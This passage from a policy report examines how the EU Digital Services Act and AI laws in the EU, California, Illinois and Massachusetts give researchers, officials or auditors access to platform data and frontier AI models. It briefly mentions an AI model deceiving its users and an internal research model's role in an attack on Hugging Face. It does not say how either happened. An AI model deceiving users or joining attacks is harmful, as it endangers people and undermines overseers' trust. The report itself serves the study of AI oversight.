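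Researchers may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, the DSA's term for serious harms that can arise from a platform's design or use. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) sorts these into the spread of illegal content and risks to democratic processes, fundamental rights and public health. The platform decides whether an applicant qualifies, which gives it a near-veto unless the European Commission steps in.

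### Asking a regulator for non-public data

Article 40(4) lets approved academics, called vetted researchers, obtain data that a platform doesn't make public. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a supplementary law usually known as the delegated act, gives examples of this data, including what individual users saw, how the platform moderated content and the results of its tests of new features.

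In each EU country a regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator handles the applications. It is an access intermediary, and its role is close to that of a designated broker, except that data go straight from the platform to the researcher. The procedure has six steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base or to the coordinator at home, which makes a first assessment and passes the application on.
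2. The coordinator in the platform's country decides within 80 working days whether the application meets seven conditions. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose funding, protect the data, show that the request is necessary and proportionate, use the data for a permitted purpose, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
3. If the application meets them all, the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request", which specifies the data, the form of access and the deadline.
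4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative.
5. The coordinator decides on the change within another 15 days, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. The delegated act also allows for mediation.
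6. The platform provides access, for example through a database or an API. The coordinator can end this access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

A platform can't object on the ground that the research might embarrass it, and it has no right to approve the results before publication. But even a flawless application can take 16 weeks to result in an order, and an objection can add another 30 days.

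The Commission enforces both routes. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). If the company ignores the decision, the Commission can add daily penalties.

### The vetted route's first year

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Most sought data from social media companies, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official acknowledged that no researcher had yet obtained any data but said regulators were getting closer to granting access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

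Four months later, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that coordinators had still approved no applications (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). By then, 80 working days had passed since the May count, so all 49 applicants would have had an answer if the time limit had run without interruption. Some had probably been refused, had withdrawn or were supplying more information. Weller said coordinators questioned applicants over several rounds before they would even consider approval.

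DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is a research team's account of its refused application for TikTok data. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received its answer on 19 February. According to the account, the application failed five of the seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers, said enough about their independence from commercial interests, or shown that they could keep the data secure. Two members had taken part in a European Research Council pilot of this procedure, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to fully explain the refusal. The coordinator answered roughly on time, but the team received only a list of things to fix.

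Some researchers in Germany also seem to have chosen the wrong route. By January 2026 Germany's coordinator had received nine applications, and six of the applicants had withdrawn because they could use the simpler public-data route (Bundesnetzagentur, *Öffentliches Protokoll über die 7. Sitzung des Beirates*, 2026). The coordinator did not know whether that route had given them what they needed. By June it had forwarded three applications to Ireland, which had refused one and was still considering the other two (Bundesnetzagentur, *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator*, 2026).

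Ireland is a bottleneck because so many technology companies have their European base there. In 2025 its coordinator was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). A German applicant can get advice in Germany but can challenge only the Irish decision. The survey asked 116 researchers about their needs, readiness and expected barriers. It took place before the vetted route opened, so it does not measure how well the procedure works.

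### Mixed results for public data

The public-data route has at least given researchers some data, but access varies sharply by platform. X has rejected about three quarters of the applications it received, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. These figures rely partly on researchers who chose to report their experiences, so the true rates may differ.

Bekavac and Mayer summarise complaints about opaque vetting, unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Many platforms also make researchers accept lengthy contracts. Some reject projects on the grounds that they do not *exclusively* help people understand systemic risks in the EU. On that reading, a platform could turn down a study comparing hate speech in Germany and the United States because the United States is outside the EU.

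An approved application doesn't guarantee good data either. Platforms decide which formats, types of account and historical records to include. Meta's Content Library, for instance, omits more than half of the data fields that Instagram sends to a browser. As a result, researchers often cannot tell what is missing from the public data they have a legal right to access.

### Two years from investigation to fine

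In January 2024 the Commission asked 17 large services how they were giving researchers public data. In a study of early applications, the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung praised some platforms' efforts but found that researchers still faced significant hurdles.

On 30 April that year, less than six weeks before the European elections, the Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta, partly over its plan to close CrowdTangle without what the Commission considered an adequate replacement. Meta still closed the tool on 14 August, almost a year after the duty to share public data had taken effect. Two days later the Commission asked Meta how it was complying with that duty. The law could not prevent the closure because it guarantees access to public data rather than to any particular tool, and Meta could cite the Content Library as its way of providing that access.

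In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that both Meta and TikTok had broken the duty. It thought their procedures and tools were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Companies can contest such findings, or avoid a fine by making binding commitments, as the Chinese shopping site AliExpress had already done. When the Commission described its enforcement on researcher access in May 2026, it mentioned AliExpress and a fine on X but no final decision against Meta or TikTok.

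The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, two years after opening its investigation. Part of the fine was for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. X's terms forbade eligible researchers from collecting that data automatically. The other breaches concerned X's paid verification badges and advertising archive.

X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026. It still submitted a plan in late April for improving researcher access and its advertising archive, and a board of national coordinators was due to give its opinion on the plan, according to Bundesnetzagentur. The court does not appear to have ruled on the fine. The same court took more than two years to reject the retailer Zalando's challenge to being covered by the DSA's strictest rules, so X's case could last into 2028.

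Even a large fine deters less when it is delayed. At the discount rate in the earlier example, a €120 million fine two years away is equivalent to a fine of about €59 million today. A company would discount it further for the chance that the Commission never imposes it.

### A lawsuit before the German election

Researchers have also gone to court to try to enforce the duty themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, wanted public data from X to study online debate before Germany's federal election on 23 February 2025. On 6 February a Berlin court ordered X to provide access immediately. X contested the order, as *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* notes, and the election took place before the dispute ended.

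The case shows that a national court can order access far faster than the Commission can finish an investigation. But a company that objects may be able to delay until the data are no longer useful. Peers writes in an October 2026 update that EU case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can sue platforms for breaking the DSA. If the courts confirm that they can, researchers will depend less on the Commission's priorities, although few could afford to fight a large company without help.

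### Before CrowdTangle closed, and now

CrowdTangle's users had no legal right to it, but they needed far less paperwork than the DSA requires:

| | CrowdTangle at its peak | EU public-data route | EU vetted route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Newsrooms (including commercial ones), academics, fact-checkers and similar partners that Facebook approved | Independent researchers at universities and nonprofits | Independent researchers at research organisations |
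| Data | Public posts, mainly from large pages and groups | Public data, as each platform interprets the term | Non-public data that a coordinator orders a platform to share |
| Permitted subjects | Any | Systemic risks in the EU | Systemic risks in the EU and platforms' efforts to reduce them |
| Who decides | Facebook | The platform, under threat of a fine | The coordinator |
| Results | Tens of thousands of users | Approval rates from about a quarter at X to three quarters at TikTok | No approvals by mid-September 2026 |

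A journalist who tracked false stories in 2020 has therefore lost a tool and gained no clear right to data. An academic who studies European elections is in a better position, because Meta cannot simply end access to public data in the EU. An academic who needs internal data has gained a right that has so far given little access in practice.

Researchers don't have to be based in the EU to use Article 40, so an American university could apply to study a risk in France, though not an American election. Research on countries outside the EU still depends on what companies choose to offer, but some of it benefits indirectly from the law. Meta built the Content Library partly to meet regulatory requirements, for example, and also accepts applications from researchers outside the EU.

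In August 2026 Meta agreed to new protections for American teenagers in a legal settlement, subject to court approval, and the UK government said it expected similar ones for British users. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. British researchers have no legal right to the data they would need to do so.

### Whether the duty beat voluntary access

The duty has probably done better for public data. The strongest evidence is X, formerly Twitter, which ended its voluntary programme for academics within months of Elon Musk's takeover. Musk's company has since contested a fine under the DSA, but it has also had to submit a plan for giving researchers access. It faces no comparable pressure outside the EU. The gain is still modest, because X rejects most applicants.

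For internal data, voluntary cooperation has so far produced more than the legal duty. Facebook's collaboration with academics on the 2020 election yielded large experiments on people's feeds, whereas the vetted route produced no datasets in its first ten months. But Facebook chose to take part in that project and has not repeated it. A few approvals could put the vetted route ahead, particularly if one forced a platform to hand over data it would never have volunteered.

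The law may also have led platforms to abandon the research broker they had promised. At least 20 months passed between their withdrawal and the earliest date that researchers could be approved under the law's vetted route. A transitional rule could have prevented this gap by requiring companies to keep their voluntary commitments until the legal route had delivered data.

### Which obstacles would return with AI models

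The slow procedure would hinder research more in AI, because a developer may replace a model before a researcher has finished applying to study it, while a social media archive usually remains useful for years. The DSA also grants vetted status only for the specific research in an application, and a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each. Under the same rules, a researcher who wanted to compare five developers' models would have only about a 24% chance of getting access to all five if each application had an independent 75% chance of success. An AI law could avoid much of this by accrediting researchers once and letting them use that status with every developer.

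Applicants would also struggle to request things they don't know exist. The DSA requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns reports that Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial. An outsider who wants to know how an AI model came to deceive its users may not know which saved versions, internal tests or training records the developer kept. Embedded evaluators could help by checking that a developer's catalogue is complete, even if they could not reveal the contents.

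A law's stated purpose can also exclude useful research. Van de Kerkhof (2025) explains in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* that access depends on a link to systemic risk. Much AI research begins with a general question about how a model works, and its relevance to safety may emerge only later. Researchers who must name a harm in advance might miss unexpected ones. A broader purpose, such as understanding a model's behaviour and effects, would reduce this problem but give the broker more applications to assess.

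Disputes over what counts as data would take a different form for AI. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that because the DSA never defines "data", platforms can narrow it to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Researchers studying a closed AI model often need to run experiments as well as receive records. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, so Article 40 will apply to it, but the main duties begin only four months after designation. Data about what ChatGPT showed its users would fit the law fairly easily, but it is much less clear that a researcher could demand to test an unreleased model or study its weights.

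Privacy rules would matter less for AI models, but the security checks for deeper access could be at least as demanding. The refused TikTok application suggests that regulators should offer standard contracts and approved secure facilities from the start. Otherwise each university would have to work out what evidence would satisfy the regulator.

An AI regulator would also need enough staff in the right place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have European bases in Dublin, so a law that assigned oversight by country of establishment could leave Ireland with most of the work again. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* points to a lack of funding as well as bottlenecks, and researchers would need money for computing as well as for applying. The levy discussed earlier could pay for both.

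American political pressure would probably be stronger. The Commission adopted the delegated act a month before a deadline in EU-US trade talks (Seiling, Ohme and colleagues, *Time To Deliver*, 2025). In December 2025, less than three weeks after the fine on X, the US government barred several Europeans from entering the country, including both managing directors of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. One of them was then deputy chair of the German coordinator's advisory board, according to the Bundesnetzagentur.

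This pressure did not stop the Commission from adopting the delegated act or fining X, and there is no clear evidence that it delayed researchers' applications. But a European access duty for AI would be harder to defend against the charge that the EU is singling out American firms, because most leading developers of closed models are American. Nearly half of the companies subject to the DSA's strictest rules are not. Washington would also have more reason to object to an AI duty, because it treats advanced AI as a matter of national security.

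## Legal duties of outside access for AI models and how secure they are

Legislators wrote the Digital Services Act for online platforms, but Europe and the United States also have laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful AI models. A few of these laws require developers to give outsiders access. The outsiders are mostly government officials or auditors whom the developer hires, and independent researchers gain much less from the laws.

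### The European Commission's power to examine a model

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission examine general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can check whether a developer is obeying the act if the company's documents aren't enough to tell. It can also investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, especially after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

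Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for a model's source code, its weights and access to the computers that run it. It can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The developer can't impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. These powers go further than the terms OpenAI gave its embedded evaluators, at least for the model itself, but they don't include a right to candid conversations with staff.

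The Commission can do the work itself or appoint outside experts. It can choose them from applicants to a public call or from its scientific panel, to which it appointed 60 people in June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). A developer may object to an expert in writing but has no veto. The Commission must consider an expert's ties to any developer, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against organisations such as METR and Apollo, because they gained experience inside developers through the kind of agreement the Commission must consider.

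A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the market while it investigates, if it has initial evidence that the developer broke the law.

The experts must keep confidential information secret, so the public may learn little unless the Commission publishes the results. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have ordered access to any model. Its two-year investigation of X under the Digital Services Act suggests that punishing a refusal could take a long time.

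It is also uncertain whether the power covers models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act may apply to internal models. If the courts rule that it does not, the Commission will be unable to examine a dangerous model until the developer is ready to release it.

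### When a developer can do without an outside evaluator

The AI Act requires developers to test the models that pose the greatest risks, but doesn't require them to use outsiders. The commitment to use outsiders is in a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

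Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to running their own tests. The code allows two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through a full risk assessment.
- The developer looked for a qualified evaluator early on, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not find one. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

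The second exception reflects a shortage of organisations that can test for the most serious dangers. But a developer writes its own call for evaluators, so it could discourage them by offering too little time or demanding too much secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to claim that no evaluator exists, because several already work with them, but a developer that has never hosted one could do so more easily.

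The code's signatories also agree that, after releasing a model, they will give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. These terms resemble the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, with free access added.

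Each developer chooses among applicants using its own published criteria, and the code doesn't define an adequate number. Participation is voluntary, so a signatory can leave without breaking the AI Act, although it would then have to prove its compliance some other way. The Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets fines, which gives companies a modest legal incentive to stay.

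### California's duty to describe outside testing

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require developers to give any outside evaluators access, so a company could presumably comply by reporting that it had used none.

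The law requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so if the framework promises outside evaluations, skipping them could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer can remove the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Companies would send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, instead of making those assessments public.

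This was the second time in two years that California had failed to mandate outside audits. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required third-party audits of developers' safety measures, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

SB 53 relies heavily on what companies disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing quickly, but concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. SB 53 also creates a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, if the state funds it. The cluster could help academics run open models, but it would not give them access to closed ones.

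### Annual audits in Illinois, starting in 2028

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is the first US state law that requires large AI developers to admit an independent auditor. It passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

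The developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor can have no other financial interest in the developer and the fee can't depend on the results. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can set security and confidentiality rules, according to Wilson Sonsini.

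These protections are useful, but the audit covers only compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without having to judge whether the tests were good or the model is safe. The law gives no access to academics with other questions about the model, though it does require some publication of the results.

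The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. That is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to need an audit. Private citizens can't sue under the law, so a researcher who suspected an audit was a sham would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

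Several technology trade groups opposed the audits because there were no certified auditors or agreed methods yet. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls this argument weak and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed had a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

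Illinois kept its audits but delayed them until January 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect. Europe's experience suggests this delay is risky, because social media companies dropped many of their voluntary commitments there shortly before auditors could check them. An AI developer could similarly make its framework vaguer before the audits begin. Researchers could check for this by comparing the frameworks companies publish in early 2027 with those in force when the audits start.

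### The Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every 120 days

The Massachusetts Senate has voted for much more demanding requirements. A floor amendment (Massachusetts Senate, 2026) includes an annual compliance audit like the one in Illinois, but also requires independent evaluators to examine the models themselves at least every 120 days. If both measures took effect as scheduled, a large developer would undergo at least six of these evaluations by the end of 2028, but only one Illinois audit.

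The evaluators would assess each type of catastrophic risk and how well the models could automate AI research. They would also review the risk report that the developer must publish at least every 180 days, and say whether they disagreed with it or thought its redactions were inappropriate. The report would cover internal models if they were materially more capable than any model the developer had released.

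The developer would have to give the evaluators its most capable models and all other materials they reasonably needed, and answer their relevant questions. It could restrict note-taking or require them to work on its premises. The evaluators, not the developer, would publish the report within 30 days of delivering it to the developer, with redactions only on grounds the law allows.

Developers would still choose their evaluators, and could pay them at market rates if no other money was available. This weakens the amendment's ban on financial dependence, since an organisation that relies on one developer's repeat business has a reason to please it. To reduce this problem, the amendment would have the attorney general set standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system and arrange public or pooled funding if the legislature provides the money. The attorney general would also support new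 organisations seeking to become evaluators. A university group might qualify, but only to carry out the required evaluations, not its own research.

The companies disagree about the proposal. Anthropic calls it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). OpenAI wants states to follow Illinois instead. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine. Google also opposes the terms, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

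OpenAI also warns that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people. But the amendment sets a schedule for evaluations and doesn't require developers to finish one before a release, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Any delay would more likely come from the workload, since three or more evaluations a year would take up the time of the engineers and security staff who prepare releases. Anthropic could probably meet the duty more easily than most of its rivals, because METR already works inside the company. Its support may be sincere, but the law would also bring competitors' costs closer to its own.

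The proposal could easily fail for reasons unrelated to AI. It is part of a $575.4 million economic development package that contains a controversial tax change, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House voted 148 to 2 for a version without rules for advanced AI, and six legislators have been negotiating since 30 July. Mendelsohn explains that the bill will lapse if the chambers don't agree on a final version by the end of the session on 5 January 2027. In early December, one of the chief budget legislators was optimistic, while another said they might not finish all the bills under negotiation. Governor Maura Healey, who did not include the AI rules in her original proposal, would also have to agree.

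### Federal bills, and attempts to override the states

Congress has considered stronger duties but enacted none. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to a government testing programme before release. Developers would have to supply code, training data and weights on request, and releasing a model without complying would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The testers would work for the Department of Energy, so the bill would do little for independent researchers. The more recent FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private verifiers hired by the developers.

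On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord, a single senator reportedly blocked a bill for mandatory review. One objection can stop the Senate from passing a bill by unanimous consent. Supporters can still seek an ordinary vote, but that takes more time and needs broader support.

A federal law could also remove the duties that states have created. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and a later attempt to override them through defence legislation also failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but lawsuits and the threat of losing federal money can make legislators more cautious. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal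 government as actively opposed to state regulation of the most advanced models.

OpenAI has proposed a different route to a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". If enough states pass nearly identical laws, companies can treat them as one set of rules, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. This could make the existing duties more secure, because a company would gain little from repeal in one state. It could also make the Illinois audit the most that states require. OpenAI has already cited the Illinois law in arguing against the stronger Massachusetts terms.

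In his November essay, Dario Amodei favours a more ambitious federal law. It would include embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. He calls this an early outline, and Anthropic has begun to follow parts of it voluntarily. None of the five principles covers access for researchers who want to choose their own questions.

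### The US testing centre and the White House

A public broker would need protection from the government as well as from developers. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, shows why. Besides the reported request that its staff answer informally to the White House, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

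The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and a replacement resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. OpenAI has asked the government to give the centre more money and support.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months before October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. The administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

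Closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. There is no public evidence that anyone at the White House altered a finding or ordered the centre to stop publishing, and the report about informal supervision relies on anonymous sources. But the public can no longer see the results, even though no developer is known to have withdrawn from its testing agreement. A broker run by a similar agency would need guaranteed funding as well as the fixed terms of office and published decisions discussed earlier.

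### No AI law yet creates a designated broker

The main laws and proposals give access to different people and for different purposes:

| | EU AI Act | EU code of practice | California | Illinois | Massachusetts Senate proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Commission staff and appointed experts | Outside evaluators | Nobody, unless the developer chooses to admit them | An auditor | An auditor and one or more evaluators |
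| Who chooses them | The Commission | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, with state standards for evaluators |
| Depth of access | Up to everything employees can reach, including weights | Enough for the evaluation; after release, also reasoning and a version with few safeguards | Whatever the developer allows | Materials needed to check compliance | Necessary materials and the most capable models |
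| Who sees the findings | The Commission, which must protect confidential information | The developer and the AI Office; evaluators with access after release can publish | The public sees the developer's summary | The developer, and the public through required publication | The public, with limited redactions |
| Cost of refusal | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | A signatory must show compliance another way | Up to $1 million if the developer breaks its own framework | Up to $3 million per violation | The amendment sets no separate penalty |
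| What independent researchers gain | A role only if the Commission appoints them | Possible free access if a developer selects them | Reports to read | Audit results to read | Detailed evaluations to read, and possible funding to become evaluators |

No AI law appears to designate an intermediary that can require developers to give access to researchers with their own projects. The EU code offers those researchers the most, but it lets developers choose which applicants to accept. The Commission can overrule a developer only to answer its own questions. The Digital Services Act will soon give researchers a right to some of ChatGPT's data, but no clear right to experiment on the model.

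Combining parts of the existing schemes could produce something close to a broker. The Commission already has the power to obtain deep access and a process for appointing experts. A new law could let qualified academics propose evaluations and publish the results after a security review. In Massachusetts, a pooled fund could pay for projects that evaluators propose, so that they would not depend on developers for every assignment.

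### Whether law outlasts goodwill

Companies can weaken a proposed legal duty before it becomes law. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have finished work on four bills that at some point required outside audits of advanced AI. Only the Illinois requirement became law, and it takes effect a year later than first planned. Industry pressure probably explains some of these losses, but not all. California Governor Gavin Newsom had other objections to SB 1047, and the lack of established auditors was a practical concern even if opponents exaggerated it.

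A developer's support can help an audit requirement pass but doesn't guarantee it. SB 53 lost its audit requirement despite Anthropic's support, while the Illinois bill, which both Anthropic and OpenAI supported, kept its requirement. Two cases are too few to show that OpenAI's support was decisive, but they suggest that legislators find it easier to impose duties that leading companies already accept. If so, laws may mostly make current good practice compulsory and do less to secure access that companies dislike.

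The duties have held up better after passage than before it. Both attempts in Congress to override state AI laws failed. In Europe, the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, but the Commission's current text shows no change to its power to evaluate models. These signs are encouraging, but the laws are new. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no developer is publicly known to have refused an evaluation that an AI law required.

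For now, developers in the United States give the deepest access voluntarily. If a new chief executive ended METR's work at Anthropic, SB 53 might require the company to explain a change to its published framework, but no state law in force would restore the access. The Illinois act would guarantee an auditor from 2028, but with a much narrower task. The Massachusetts proposal would replace more of what the public had lost, because outsiders would keep examining the company's most capable models and publishing their own conclusions, though Anthropic could choose a different evaluator.

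Legal duties have the clearest advantage over voluntary access at companies that have not volunteered. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, all earn more than $500 million a year, so Illinois could require audits at all three if their models are large enough, even if they never admit an embedded evaluator. European officials could demand far deeper access from the same companies. Neither law, however, lets an academic decide what to investigate.
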